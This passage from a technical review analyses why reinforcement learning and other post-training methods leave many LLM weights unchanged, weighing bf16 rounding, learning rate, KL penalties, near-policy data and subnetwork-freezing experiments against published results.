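In OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published each training stage, 39 percent of the weights were identical before and after DPO, and 52 percent were identical before and after the RL stage that followed. A simple count, which includes every direction at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest, put the DPO update at 91 percent of full rank and the RL update at 92 percent. But only 13 percent of the directions in the DPO update and 3 percent in the RL update were stronger than those produced by rounding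 alone in a simulation. The simulation exaggerates the rounding error for weights that barely move, so some of the weaker directions may also be real. Even so, the simple count is not enough to show that these updates use almost every direction.

The simple count can be high for reasons other than rounding. Altaf also fine-tuned models with their weights stored in fp32, which left at most about one weight in 100,000 unchanged. In one of these runs, which used DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update still had 97 percent of full rank by the simple count, close to the 99.6 percent of a random matrix.

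Stable rank gives a very different result for the same DPO update. It divides the total squared strength of all directions by the squared strength of the strongest one, so even many weak directions add little. The update's stable rank was only 5 percent of the maximum, compared with 44 percent for a random matrix. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

Neither measure indicates what the model learned. Altaf repeated the DPO run after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The resulting update had almost the same rank as the original by both measures.

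## Learning rate and length of training

A higher learning rate or a longer run moves weights further. If rounding hides small movements, both should lower sparsity, and in most of the available measurements they do. Published comparisons of RL and SFT rarely control for learning rate or number of steps, so it is less clear whether RL would still change fewer weights than SFT if these were equal.

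### The effect of a higher learning rate

Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with GRPO at a range of learning rates and compared bf16 copies of the weights taken one or more steps apart. Sparsity fell as the learning rate rose, but at every stable rate most values still stayed the same from step to step. Runs became unstable above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

Comparing a live deployment with the benchmark runs gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the deployment, which used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the compressed updates for a model with 7 billion weights averaged 108 megabytes, about 1/130 of the full model. In the benchmark runs at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, they averaged about 1/79 of the full model. The updates were thus about 1.6 times as large at triple the rate, although the deployment also used different Adam settings and could fit up to eight optimizer steps between uploads.

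The start of the benchmark runs is a cleaner test, because the learning rate changed while the model, the data and the number format stayed the same. Over the first 20 steps, the rate rose steadily from zero to its full value of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and per-step sparsity fell from near 100 percent to about 98 percent.

Sparsity then recovered to between 99 and 99.5 percent within another 20 to 30 steps, even though the rate stayed at its maximum. Something besides the learning rate must have made the early steps larger. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that growing gradients temporarily enlarged Adam's steps, because its two running averages react at different speeds. It is also plausible that gradients agreed more with each other early in the run, when accuracy rose fastest, which would have the same effect.

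Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in an RL run to push small updates past the rounding threshold, and report that most of the sparsity disappeared. They do not give the rates or the percentages, or say how well the model performed. They reasonably take the result as evidence that the unchanged weights had nonzero gradients, since Adam does not move a weight whose gradient is always zero, however high the rate. But the test cannot distinguish their steering theory from rounding alone, because both predict that larger steps will make more changes visible.

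The most detailed figures come from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B students for 150 steps on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than $10^{-6}$.

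| Learning rate | Weights unchanged after 150 steps | Change in average score on seven unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 85.3–89.6% | at most 1.3 points |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 51.9–60.0% | down 11.2–14.0 points |

On the arithmetic task they also tried learning rates between $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and sparsity fell almost linearly as the rate rose. Under one of their two training objectives, students trained at either rate in the table scored 71 to 73 percent on the tasks they had trained for. The higher rate therefore changed several times as many weights without improving the scores.

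These runs were probably in pure bf16, judging by how many weights stayed the same. If the students' weights are about as large as those of Llama-3.2-3B, the rounding threshold predicts that steps equal to the learning rate would leave about 89 percent of weights unchanged at the lower rate and 48 percent at the higher one. With fp32 master weights, the bell-curve model used earlier to estimate whole runs predicts only about 44 and 10 percent, even if the steps point in random directions. If the runs were in pure bf16, the nearly straight line would reflect how many weights are small enough to change at each rate.

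### Learning rates in pure bf16 training

In pure bf16, lowering the learning rate slows training because each step is smaller and rounding erases a larger share of it. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) measured the combined effect in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. They define an "update factor" $\phi(\eta)$ as the fraction of a step's expected loss reduction that remains after rounding. The factor is one with fp32 master weights.

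To measure the factor for bf16, they took a model partway through an SFT run and calculated how rounding would change its next update at different learning rates. The factor grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, then levelled off. In the proportional range, halving the learning rate halves both the step and the useful fraction of it that survives rounding, so the loss falls only a quarter as much.

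The researchers conjecture that the factor grows because the share of weights that change is proportional to the learning rate. They assume that the surviving changes are about as useful per weight as the full update would have been. But their main measurement is of the loss, not the number of changed weights.

The update factor also affects which learning rate works best. If $k$ is the number of transformer layers in training, and each contributes about equally, the expected reduction in the loss is proportional to

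$$k\,\eta\,\phi(\eta).$$

Chen and colleagues assume that the best learning rate keeps this quantity about the same for any $k$. With fp32 master weights, $\phi = 1$, so the best rate is proportional to $1/k$. In pure bf16, $\phi$ is proportional to $\eta$, so the best rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The best rates in their experiments roughly followed both rules in SFT and DPO on models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and in RL with verifiable rewards on a model with 8 billion.

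For example, going from one trainable layer to sixteen should lower the best rate sixteenfold with master weights, but only fourfold without them. The best rate for pure bf16 training therefore falls more slowly as the number of trainable layers grows, though this doesn't mean it is always higher. The slower fall helps explain why Hugging Face's small RL experiment in pure bf16 converged only after the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold.

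### How small steps add up

With fp32 master weights, the result depends on whether successive steps point in the same direction. In the earlier example of a weight near 0.01 in the middle of its rounding cell, steps of exactly $\eta = 10^{-6}$ carry the weight out of the cell at about the 31st step if they all have the same sign. If the signs are random, the weight's typical distance from the start after $N$ steps is $\eta\sqrt{N}$. This is about $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ after 300 steps, a little over half the distance to the edge of the cell, and $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$ after 3,000 steps, which is past the edge.

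The table shows the share of such weights whose bf16 value would equal its starting value. It also includes a case where 52 percent of the steps go in one direction and 48 percent in the other.

| Steps | All in one direction | 52% in one direction | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0% | 85% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 5% | 42% |
| 8,000 | 0% | under 0.1% | 27% |

The slight imbalance has little effect at first but dominates in a long run. After 3,000 steps it has moved the weight by $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, about four times the distance to the edge of the cell. A weight can therefore keep its bf16 value through thousands of steps only if its updates cancel almost perfectly or are much smaller than the learning rate.

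When the signs of the updates are random, a tenfold increase in the learning rate moves a weight ten times as far, but a tenfold increase in the number of steps moves it only about three times as far. Thirty random steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ would leave 42 percent of weights unchanged, the same share as 3,000 steps at $10^{-6}$.

Real Adam steps vary in size and depend on one another, since each gradient also affects later steps. If the gradients are random, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ a typical step is only about $0.23\eta$, but neighbouring steps tend to go in the same direction. These two effects offset each other, so the distance over a long run is still about $\eta\sqrt{N}$. This also fits the step sizes that Ruan and colleagues measured, if their run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

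In mixed precision, high endpoint sparsity therefore requires both rounding and small net movement over the whole run.

### Longer runs

Sparsity also falls during real RL runs. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, it declined gradually towards about 80 percent and then seemed to level off. *Sparsity Curse* reports a similar decline during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion weights, while accuracy went up and down.

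Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the length of training matters mostly early in a run. Updates with random signs also produce a sparsity curve that flattens, so the flattening is not evidence that RL has settled on a subnetwork. In the bell-curve model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the first 100 steps change about 7.6 percent of the bf16 values, while steps 301 to 400 add about 2 percentage points, and sparsity keeps falling after that.

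Miahi and Belilovsky found a slow decline in sparsity over much shorter periods. In a distributed setup, several trainers updated separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B and combined their results at regular intervals. When the interval was lengthened from 4 steps to 16, bf16 sparsity between one combined model and the next fell from 96.2 to 95.3 percent. If the updates had random signs, the share of changed weights would have grown more, roughly doubling. However, each interval also ended with an extra update to the combined model, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

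Results from different long runs seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues use the NV-ProRL models, trained for more than 3,000 steps, as their example of long training. These models had only 38.4 and 36.3 percent of weights unchanged, less than the other RL models from the same starting point. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86.0 percent unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

The conflict comes partly from different counting rules. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero figure uses the fixed tolerance, while the NV-ProRL figures use the stricter relative rule. *Sparsity Curse* applied the fixed tolerance to two of the other models from the same starting point.

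| Model | Unchanged under the relative rule | Unchanged under the fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder | 45.5% | 70.3% |

The difference is about 24 percentage points for both models, compared with at most 2 points between the strictest and loosest tolerances for Eurus-2 7B. The counting method therefore explains much more of the low sparsity in these 1.5B models than the Eurus result suggested. If the difference is similar for the NV-ProRL models, about 60 percent of their weights would count as unchanged under the fixed tolerance.

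Such a large difference is surprising, because the fixed tolerance only misses changes to small bf16 weights. Either at least a quarter of the weights in these models are about 0.002 or smaller, or the two groups handled the published files differently, for example by comparing them in different number formats.

Even with the same rule, the NV-ProRL models would probably still be less sparse than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, despite their shorter training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero is hundreds of times larger, and Mukherjee and colleagues observed that larger models in the same family tend to have sparser updates. The runs also differ in data and starting model. Checkpoints from a single run are better evidence about the effect of training length, and in the runs above, sparsity fell as training continued.

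### RL and SFT at the same learning rate

RL usually runs at a lower learning rate than SFT, so most public comparisons mix the effects of training method and learning rate. A tenfold difference in learning rate could produce a large contrast by itself. In the bell-curve model, 1,000 steps in random directions leave about 77 percent of weights unchanged at a rate of $10^{-6}$, but only 16 percent at $10^{-5}$. The first figure is typical of RL, and the second is within the range that Zhu and colleagues measured for SFT.

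SFT updates can also be fairly sparse. *Sparsity Curse* used the fixed tolerance to compare several SFT and RL models trained from the same two starting points.

| Starting model | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.1%, 60.4% | 70.3%, 70.9%, 75.7%, 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3.2%, 21.8% | 46.5%, 76.7%, 85.7% |

Every RL model has a sparser update than the SFT models from the same starting point. But the two SFT models in the first row differ by 48 percentage points in sparsity, and one of them has a sparser update than an RL model in the second row, so SFT does not always produce dense updates. Differences in learning rate, training length or data could explain much of the variation within each group.

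No published study appears to have counted unchanged weights after RL and SFT with the same learning rate, number of steps and number format. Piskorz and colleagues came closest, with distillation experiments that compared students trained on their own answers, as in most RL, with students trained on the teacher's answers, which is closer to SFT. At the same learning rate, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged in every comparison. The learning rate affected the number of unchanged weights much more than the source of the answers did.

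This is good evidence that training on a model's own samples does not automatically make updates sparser. But both groups of students learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token, whereas RL usually gives a single reward to a whole answer. That reward is a noisier signal of how each token's probability should change, so RL gradients may reverse direction more often. If the runs used pure bf16, they were also a poor test of whether consistent updates reduce sparsity, because rounding would have erased most small updates before they could add up.

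Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, compared SFT and RL at the same learning rate and with the same amount of data. They tested how much each model relied on its weight changes, but did not count unchanged weights. When they reversed a random half of the changes after training, the RL model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 35.5 to 29.9 percent, and the SFT model's fell from 29.3 to 28.4 percent.

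In a second test, they dropped a random half of the gradient values at every step. This lowered the final score by 4.2 percentage points for RL and 0.7 points for SFT. RL and SFT updates therefore seem to differ in more than their learning rates, although the RL model also scored higher to begin with, so its score had more room to fall.

Yuan and colleagues also found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer. They specify equal learning rates only for the two tests above, so a higher SFT rate could explain some of the difference. If both runs had used the same learning rate and number of steps, the greater distance would suggest that SFT updates are more consistent in direction.

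The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to run SFT at a typical RL learning rate, such as $10^{-6}$, because RL tends to become unstable at higher rates. Both runs would need fp32 master weights and the same number of optimizer steps. If SFT left as many weights unchanged as RL, the learning rate would explain most of the usual contrast. If SFT still changed many more, its steps would have to be larger relative to the learning rate or more consistent in direction, and comparing the saved master weights would distinguish these two cases. The gradient measurements in *Do We Need Adam?* suggest that some of the contrast would remain.

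## KL penalties and near-policy training data

RL usually keeps a model close to its starting point, both because developers often add a KL penalty and because the model trains on near-policy data, which is text to which it already assigns high probability. Either could keep weight changes small, whatever the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both explanations and concluded that the penalty matters little and that near-policy data is the main cause of sparsity. Other experiments also suggest that the penalty matters little, but the claim about near-policy data is much less secure, because the comparisons behind it changed several things at once and because the way the Adam optimizer works undermines their explanation.

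### The GRPO ablation

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, once with a KL penalty and once without. The penalized run left 69.8 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 68.8 percent for the other. The difference is in the expected direction, but they report no repeat runs, so it could be noise. They also do not give the strength of the penalty, and a weak one would have little effect.

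They also use this experiment as evidence about gradient clipping. They say they compared models with and without "these regularization terms", so one run may have had both the KL penalty and clipping, and the other neither. But they label the two percentages only by the KL penalty and give no figure for a run that dropped clipping alone. If they removed both together, the result counts against both, unless the two effects happened to cancel. If they left clipping on in both runs, the experiment provides no evidence about it.

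Another reason to expect gradient clipping to have little effect on sparsity is that Adam cancels any scaling of the gradient that stays about the same from step to step. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, so it matters mainly when one batch produces an unusually large gradient. Without clipping, Adam would then take a few larger steps, followed by many smaller ones while its average of squared gradients slowly recovered. It is hard to predict whether the larger or the smaller steps would affect sparsity more.

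### Sparse updates without a penalty

Training can leave most weights unchanged even without a KL penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues examined seven models trained with SimPO, ORPO or PRIME, none of which uses the penalty, and in six of them more than three quarters of the weights were unchanged within the usual tolerance.

Zhu and colleagues chose DAPO for their own runs to rule out the KL penalty as a cause of the sparsity. Their run from Qwen3-8B-Base left 79.7 percent of its weights unchanged, almost the same as the 79.9 percent in a GRPO model from the same base. Miahi and Belilovsky also set the penalty to zero in the runs that left about 99 percent of bf16 values unchanged per step.

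A KL term does not guarantee sparse updates. DPO's objective includes one implicitly, through its reference model, yet Mukherjee and colleagues report that training with DPO on data unfamiliar to the model left only 6.8 to 7.7 percent of weights unchanged.

### Why the penalty has little hold on individual weights

At the start of a run, the trained model and the reference model are usually identical. Their KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so a small change in any direction leaves it almost unchanged and the penalty has no gradient. Once the weights have moved by a small amount $\Delta$, the penalty's gradient is approximately

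$$\nabla\left(\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right) \approx \beta F \Delta,$$

where $F$ is again the Fisher information matrix. The pull back towards the start therefore grows with distance from it. It also depends on $F$, so the penalty hardly restrains movement in directions that have little effect on the outputs. A weight can drift a long way in such a direction, and change its bf16 value several times, without the penalty opposing it.

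A simple case shows how weak the KL penalty can be. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and only the first earns a reward of 1. If the trained model gives the first answer probability $p$, raising $p$ increases the expected reward at a constant rate of 1. A penalty with coefficient $\beta$ opposes this at a rate of $\beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, this rate is zero at $p = 0.5$, about 0.004 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.022 at $p = 0.9$. With $\beta = 1$, the two rates balance at $p \approx 0.73$, and training would stop raising $p$ there.

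Adam sets the size of each step from the sum of the reward gradient and the penalty gradient. A penalty that contributes a few percent of the total seldom reverses the sign of a weight's gradient, so the steps stay about as large as they would be without it. A strong penalty could still reduce how far the weights move over a long run, and an ablation with an unstated $\beta$ does not rule that out.

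### Closeness without an explicit penalty

Even without a KL penalty, on-policy sampling tends to keep a model's outputs close to its earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with rejection sampling, which draws answers from the model and discards the wrong ones. They prove that the distribution of the remaining answers is the closest to the model's own, in KL divergence, among all distributions that contain only correct answers.

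For example, suppose a model gives answer A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and only B and C are correct. Discarding A raises B to 75 percent and C to 25 percent, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.92 from the original. A supervised dataset in which every answer is C is equally correct, but a model that learned to copy it exactly would have a divergence of about 2.3.

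Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to a whole training run. They show that when the reward is either 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward. The theorem assumes that any mixture of two possible policies is also a possible policy. That is not true of neural networks in general, so the theorem describes a tendency in their training but doesn't guarantee the result.

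Ratio clipping also limits how fast the outputs change. This is different from the gradient clipping in the ablation. PPO, GRPO and DAPO compute the ratio $r$ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated the answer, then maximize

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage. Once a token in a good answer has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable, making it still more probable no longer improves the objective, so its gradient is zero.

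But the ratio $r$ equals 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so clipping can act only on later updates that reuse the batch. Zhu and colleagues make four updates per batch, so clipping can affect only the last three. Each new batch also resets $r$ to 1, so clipping does not limit the total change over a run.

Zhu and colleagues derive a bound of order $\varepsilon^2$ from ratio clipping, but it holds only for small steps. Their general bound, the answer's length in tokens multiplied by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, is very loose. For 1,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it equals 223. In one of their DAPO runs without a KL penalty, the measured divergence from the starting model rose steadily throughout.

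Mukherjee and colleagues do not report a run without ratio clipping, so its effect on sparsity is unknown. Clipping is not necessary for sparse updates, because DPO does not use it and can still leave more than 80 percent of weights unchanged.

### The comparison of four objectives

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers or because it also learns from wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives that separate these two features. One of them, 1–0 Reinforce, weights correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

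| Objective | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | KL divergence at equal task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes | smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no | smaller |
| SimPO | outside sources | yes | larger |
| SFT | outside sources | no | larger |

The difference came from the source of the answers. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce also preserved the model's earlier abilities better than SimPO and SFT did. This is good evidence that on-policy sampling keeps a model's outputs close to their starting point, and the RL runs had no explicit KL penalty that could have kept them there instead.

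Shenfeld and colleagues do not report how many weights each objective changed, so their results are not evidence about sparsity. A small change in outputs also does not necessarily mean a small change in weights.

In a separate experiment with a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The total size of the weight changes predicted it poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.34. Some models forgot little despite large weight changes, and these presumably had a small KL divergence.

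SimPO may show the reverse. In the chemistry experiment, it changed the model's outputs about as much as SFT did, yet the published SimPO models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had sparse updates. These are different models trained on different data, so the results only suggest that a model's outputs can change that much when its weight updates are sparse. Counting the unchanged weights in the four chemistry runs would show whether this happened there.

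### The near-policy data comparison

Mukherjee and colleagues base their case for near-policy data on six training runs or published models.

| Model | Method | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct samples | near-policy | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++, which repeats the sampling and filtering during training | near-policy | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | SFT | foreign | 6.8% |
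| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | DPO | foreign | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | foreign | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | DPO after SFT on the same data | near-policy | 81.4% |

SFT and DPO each produce sparse updates in some cases and dense updates in others, and the training data appears to predict sparsity far better than the method does. If the figures are sound, RL is not the only method that produces sparse updates.

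However, the compared runs differ in more than their training data. Both near-policy SFT examples start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the foreign SFT example uses a Llama model. The paper gives no learning rates or step counts for these runs, and its appendix lists training settings only for a different experiment. The distillation results showed that a fivefold change in learning rate can change sparsity by about 30 percentage points. A run on a small set of filtered samples may also take far fewer steps than SFT on a large public dataset.

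The DPO rows have further problems. The SFT and DPO runs on foreign data have the same sparsity, 6.8 percent, which would be a surprising coincidence for two different methods. The paper's text also gives 6.8 percent for Zephyr, but the table gives 7.7, so one of these numbers may be a copying error.

Mukherjee and colleagues say the DPO runs on foreign data had no prior SFT stage, but Zephyr's developers ran SFT before DPO. If the Zephyr comparison started from the pretrained model, the 7.7 percent figure includes changes made by SFT and is a poor measure of DPO's effect.

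It is somewhat fairer to compare models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Sparsity Curse*, two ordinary SFT models from that base left 3.2 and 21.8 percent of their weights unchanged at the same tolerance, far below both figures for SFT on the model's own samples. The starting model therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but the learning rate and training length still could.

RAFT++ changed 30.6 percent of the weights, compared with 8.8 percent for the other near-policy SFT run, which used a single round of samples collected at the start. RAFT++ draws new samples as the model changes, so its data should stay at least as close to the current model as the single round. Something besides the closeness of the data, perhaps more steps or a higher learning rate, must account for a difference that large.

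The paper's own examples include Mistral-ORPO-beta, which started from a pretrained model without SFT and was trained on fixed preference data that it had not sampled. By the paper's reasoning, its update should have been dense, but 76.9 percent of its weights stayed the same. In a related ORPO model, 53.2 percent of the weights stayed the same, far more than in the DPO runs on foreign data.

### Likely text and the signs of gradients

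Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation is that probable text requires little adjustment, and this is correct for the size of the gradient. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When SFT trains on a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. This is $-0.01$ for a token with probability 0.99 and $-0.99$ for a token with probability 0.01, so plain gradient descent would take a step about a hundred times smaller for the likely token.

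Adam removes most of this difference because it cancels the scale of gradients unless they are extremely small. If both gradients stayed constant, Adam would take equally large steps for the two tokens.

Near-policy data could still make updates sparser if it made the signs of the gradients less consistent. The argument for this is theoretical. Suppose the model itself samples the training text. It picks a given token with probability $p$, which produces a gradient of $p - 1$, and picks something else with probability $1 - p$, which produces a gradient of $p$. The average is

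$$p(p-1) + (1-p)p = 0.$$

When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the average gradient is zero for every weight, and each batch contributes only noise. Discarding wrong answers or weighting answers by reward adds a signal, but that signal may be weak compared with the noise.

The table shows this calculation for a token that the model assigns a probability of 0.9. Each batch contains 100 independent examples of the same context.

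| Training text | How often it uses the token | Average gradient | Typical noise | Batches that agree on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 90% | 0 | 0.030 | about half |
| Its own samples without the wrong answers | 92% | −0.02 | 0.027 | about three quarters |
| Text that always uses the token | 100% | −0.10 | 0 | all |
| Foreign text that rarely uses it | 10% | 0.80 | 0.030 | all |

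If the model already gives a token high probability, text that always uses that token is more probable under the model than the model's own samples. The gradients from this text are small, but they all have the same sign, so Adam would take full-sized steps. High probability is therefore not enough to keep Adam's updates small. The token frequencies in the data also have to match the model's probabilities closely enough for the gradients to cancel.

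This would also affect SFT on foreign data over time. As the model learns to use the token as often as the data does, the average gradient shrinks towards zero and the updates become mostly noise. By then, earlier steps in a consistent direction have already moved the weights.

If the argument is right, larger batches should make near-policy updates less sparse at the same learning rate and number of steps, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise but not the signal. With 10,000 examples per batch instead of 100, nearly all batches of filtered samples would give the same sign.

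The numbers in the table do not apply directly to a real weight, because its gradient adds up contributions from many tokens. *Do We Need Adam?*, a later paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, provides the best available measurement. It found that successive gradients were almost unrelated in RL and almost identical in SFT, as the argument predicts. But the reward in RL is also noisier than a supplied answer, so the measurement does not show how much of the contrast comes from near-policy data.

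The same paper's SGD runs partially test gradient size, because small gradients lead to small steps under SGD. RL with SGD changed only 0.02 to 0.46 percent of the weights across mathematics, programming and a third set of automatically checked tasks, which is consistent with small gradients in RL. Testing whether near-policy data causes the small gradients would require a matching SGD run on data far from the policy, preferably with the same loss.

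### Evidence from distillation

On-policy distillation helps separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of the reward, because the student generates its own answers, as in RL, but learns from a teacher's feedback on every token.

In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), SFT left 8.1 percent of Qwen3-8B's bf16 weights unchanged, compared with 51.6 percent for on-policy distillation and 77.2 percent for RL. The distillation figure stayed between 48.6 and 57.1 percent with different teachers, a different student size and programming data.

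Both distillation and RL trained the model on its own samples, so near-policy data cannot explain the gap of about 26 points between them. The sign argument may explain it, since distillation's feedback on every token should give more consistent gradients than RL's single reward for a whole answer. A difference in learning rate or number of steps could also produce the gap.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also found that distillation on the student's own answers changed fewer weights than SFT on fixed data. In one matched comparison, distillation left 83.0 percent of weights unchanged and SFT left 26.6 percent, at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Distillation still changed fewer weights when the researchers required exact equality and when they varied the tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$.

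The paper also reports the length of each update relative to the length of the whole weight vector, which was 0.049 percent for distillation and 0.83 percent for SFT. If the weights and their movements both follow bell curves, as in the earlier estimates, rounding alone would leave about 89 percent of weights unchanged after distillation and 21 percent after SFT, both close to the measured values. Most of the difference in sparsity therefore seems to come from how far the weights moved, so near-policy data would have to increase sparsity mainly by making the weights move less.

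One of the teachers in the study, an RL-trained model called JustRL, had an unusually large and dense update. Training on a model's own samples therefore does not guarantee sparsity, even in RL. A student that learned from JustRL by on-policy distillation still had a small, sparse update.

Piskorz and colleagues' earlier result is harder to reconcile with the data explanation because, at equal learning rates, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own.

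This result is consistent with the sign argument. When a student is trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, the gradient at that position does not depend on which token the student sampled. The cancellation in the table therefore does not occur, and the student's own answers have no special advantage.

But the teacher's answers may also have been fairly probable under the student, in which case the two sets of training data differed little. Piskorz and colleagues also developed a way to generate answers from a range of policies, including ones more extreme than either the student or the teacher. A more direct test would be to train on answers from across that range, using a loss that rewards only whole answers, and count the unchanged weights.

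### Training on stale samples

Miahi and Belilovsky tested whether sparsity depends on fresh samples. In their GRPO runs, they varied how often the model generated new answers, from every optimizer step to every 32 steps. At the longest interval, some training data came from a version of the model 31 steps old. Per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5 percent, compared with about 99 percent for fresh samples. The KL penalty was set to zero, so it could not have caused the sparsity.

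The result shows that RL updates can be sparse even when the samples come from a slightly older version of the model, which matters for systems that generate answers and train at the same time. It is only weak evidence about training on answers from a person or an unrelated model. A model changes only slightly in 31 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, so it would still give its older samples nearly the same probabilities. Answers from other sources could differ far more from the model's own in wording, length and method.

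Per-step sparsity also varies little with how consistent the gradients are. If every weight moved by the full learning rate, about 95 percent of bf16 values would still be unchanged after one step. With completely random gradients, Adam's typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate, and the bell-curve model predicts that about 98.9 percent would be unchanged. The stale runs were much closer to 98.9 percent, which suggests that their gradients remained noisy.

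Consistent gradients would be much easier to distinguish from random ones over hundreds of steps, if small updates could accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky compared versions up to 32 steps apart and found more than 97.5 percent of values unchanged in every case. But if these runs used pure bf16, small updates could not have accumulated even if they all pointed in the same direction.

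## What happens when the unchanged weights are frozen

If the unchanged weights play no part in RL, freezing them from the start should make no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this and got almost the same model, with slightly better scores. But rounding alone would produce nearly the same result, and later experiments found that RL can also succeed when it trains only a random 1 percent of the weights. Freezing experiments show which weight changes training can do without, but those changes may still have had an effect when they happened.

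### Retraining only the subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way and recorded its update mask, with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for the rest. They then retrained the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied the gradients by the mask before each update, so only the subnetwork of weights marked 1 could change.

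They did this once with DPO, on Tulu 3 8B, and once with PRIME, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that match in the two trained models, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Weights that match, tolerance $10^{-4}$ | 100% | 100% |
| Average score after training all weights | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Average score after training only the subnetwork | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO training loss was also consistently lower when only the subnetwork was trained. The researchers conclude that the other weights play little role in the optimization. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match its performance when trained alone. The researchers see their result as going further, because training the subnetwork reproduced nearly the same weights as full training, as well as its performance.

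The score gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points are too small to show that freezing helps. The PRIME scores come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so the 2.4-point gain is 12 more correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The largest DPO gain, 3.5 points on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, is eight questions out of 230, and both models scored close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. The paper reports no repeat runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. The scores suggest that freezing caused no large loss.

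### Why the two models would match anyway

Much of the match between the two runs is guaranteed because the mask comes from the finished first run. A weight outside the mask ended that run at its starting value, and freezing holds it there in the second. If the two runs were as sparse as the published Tulu and Eurus-2 models, 81.4 and 77.0 percent of the weights would match automatically. Among the weights that were free to differ, about 68 percent would match for DPO and 59 percent for PRIME.

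That is still a fairly close match. In the same paper, two full DPO runs with different random seeds changed such different sets of weights that at most about 71 percent of all their weights could be equal. Those runs used smaller batches, so the comparison is rough, but freezing seems to have altered the result much less than changing the seed did.

The perfect match at $10^{-4}$ is much weaker evidence, because the untrained model would probably come close to passing the same test. The paper's tolerance table stops at $10^{-5}$, so this is an estimate based on the learning rate, which peaked at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in both runs. At that rate, a weight needs 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by $10^{-4}$, or about 40,000 steps in random directions.

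The DPO run made one pass through about 270,000 answer pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 2,100 steps, with a learning rate that rose to its peak and then declined. If the steps had random directions, a typical weight would end about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ from its starting value. Under the bell-curve model from earlier sections, about 80 percent of bf16 values would then stay the same, close to the 76.0 percent measured in the published Tulu model at the strictest tolerance, and far fewer than one weight in 10,000 would end more than $10^{-4}$ from its starting value. For the longer PRIME run, at roughly 3,500 steps, the same method predicts that fewer than one weight in 1,000 would end that far away.

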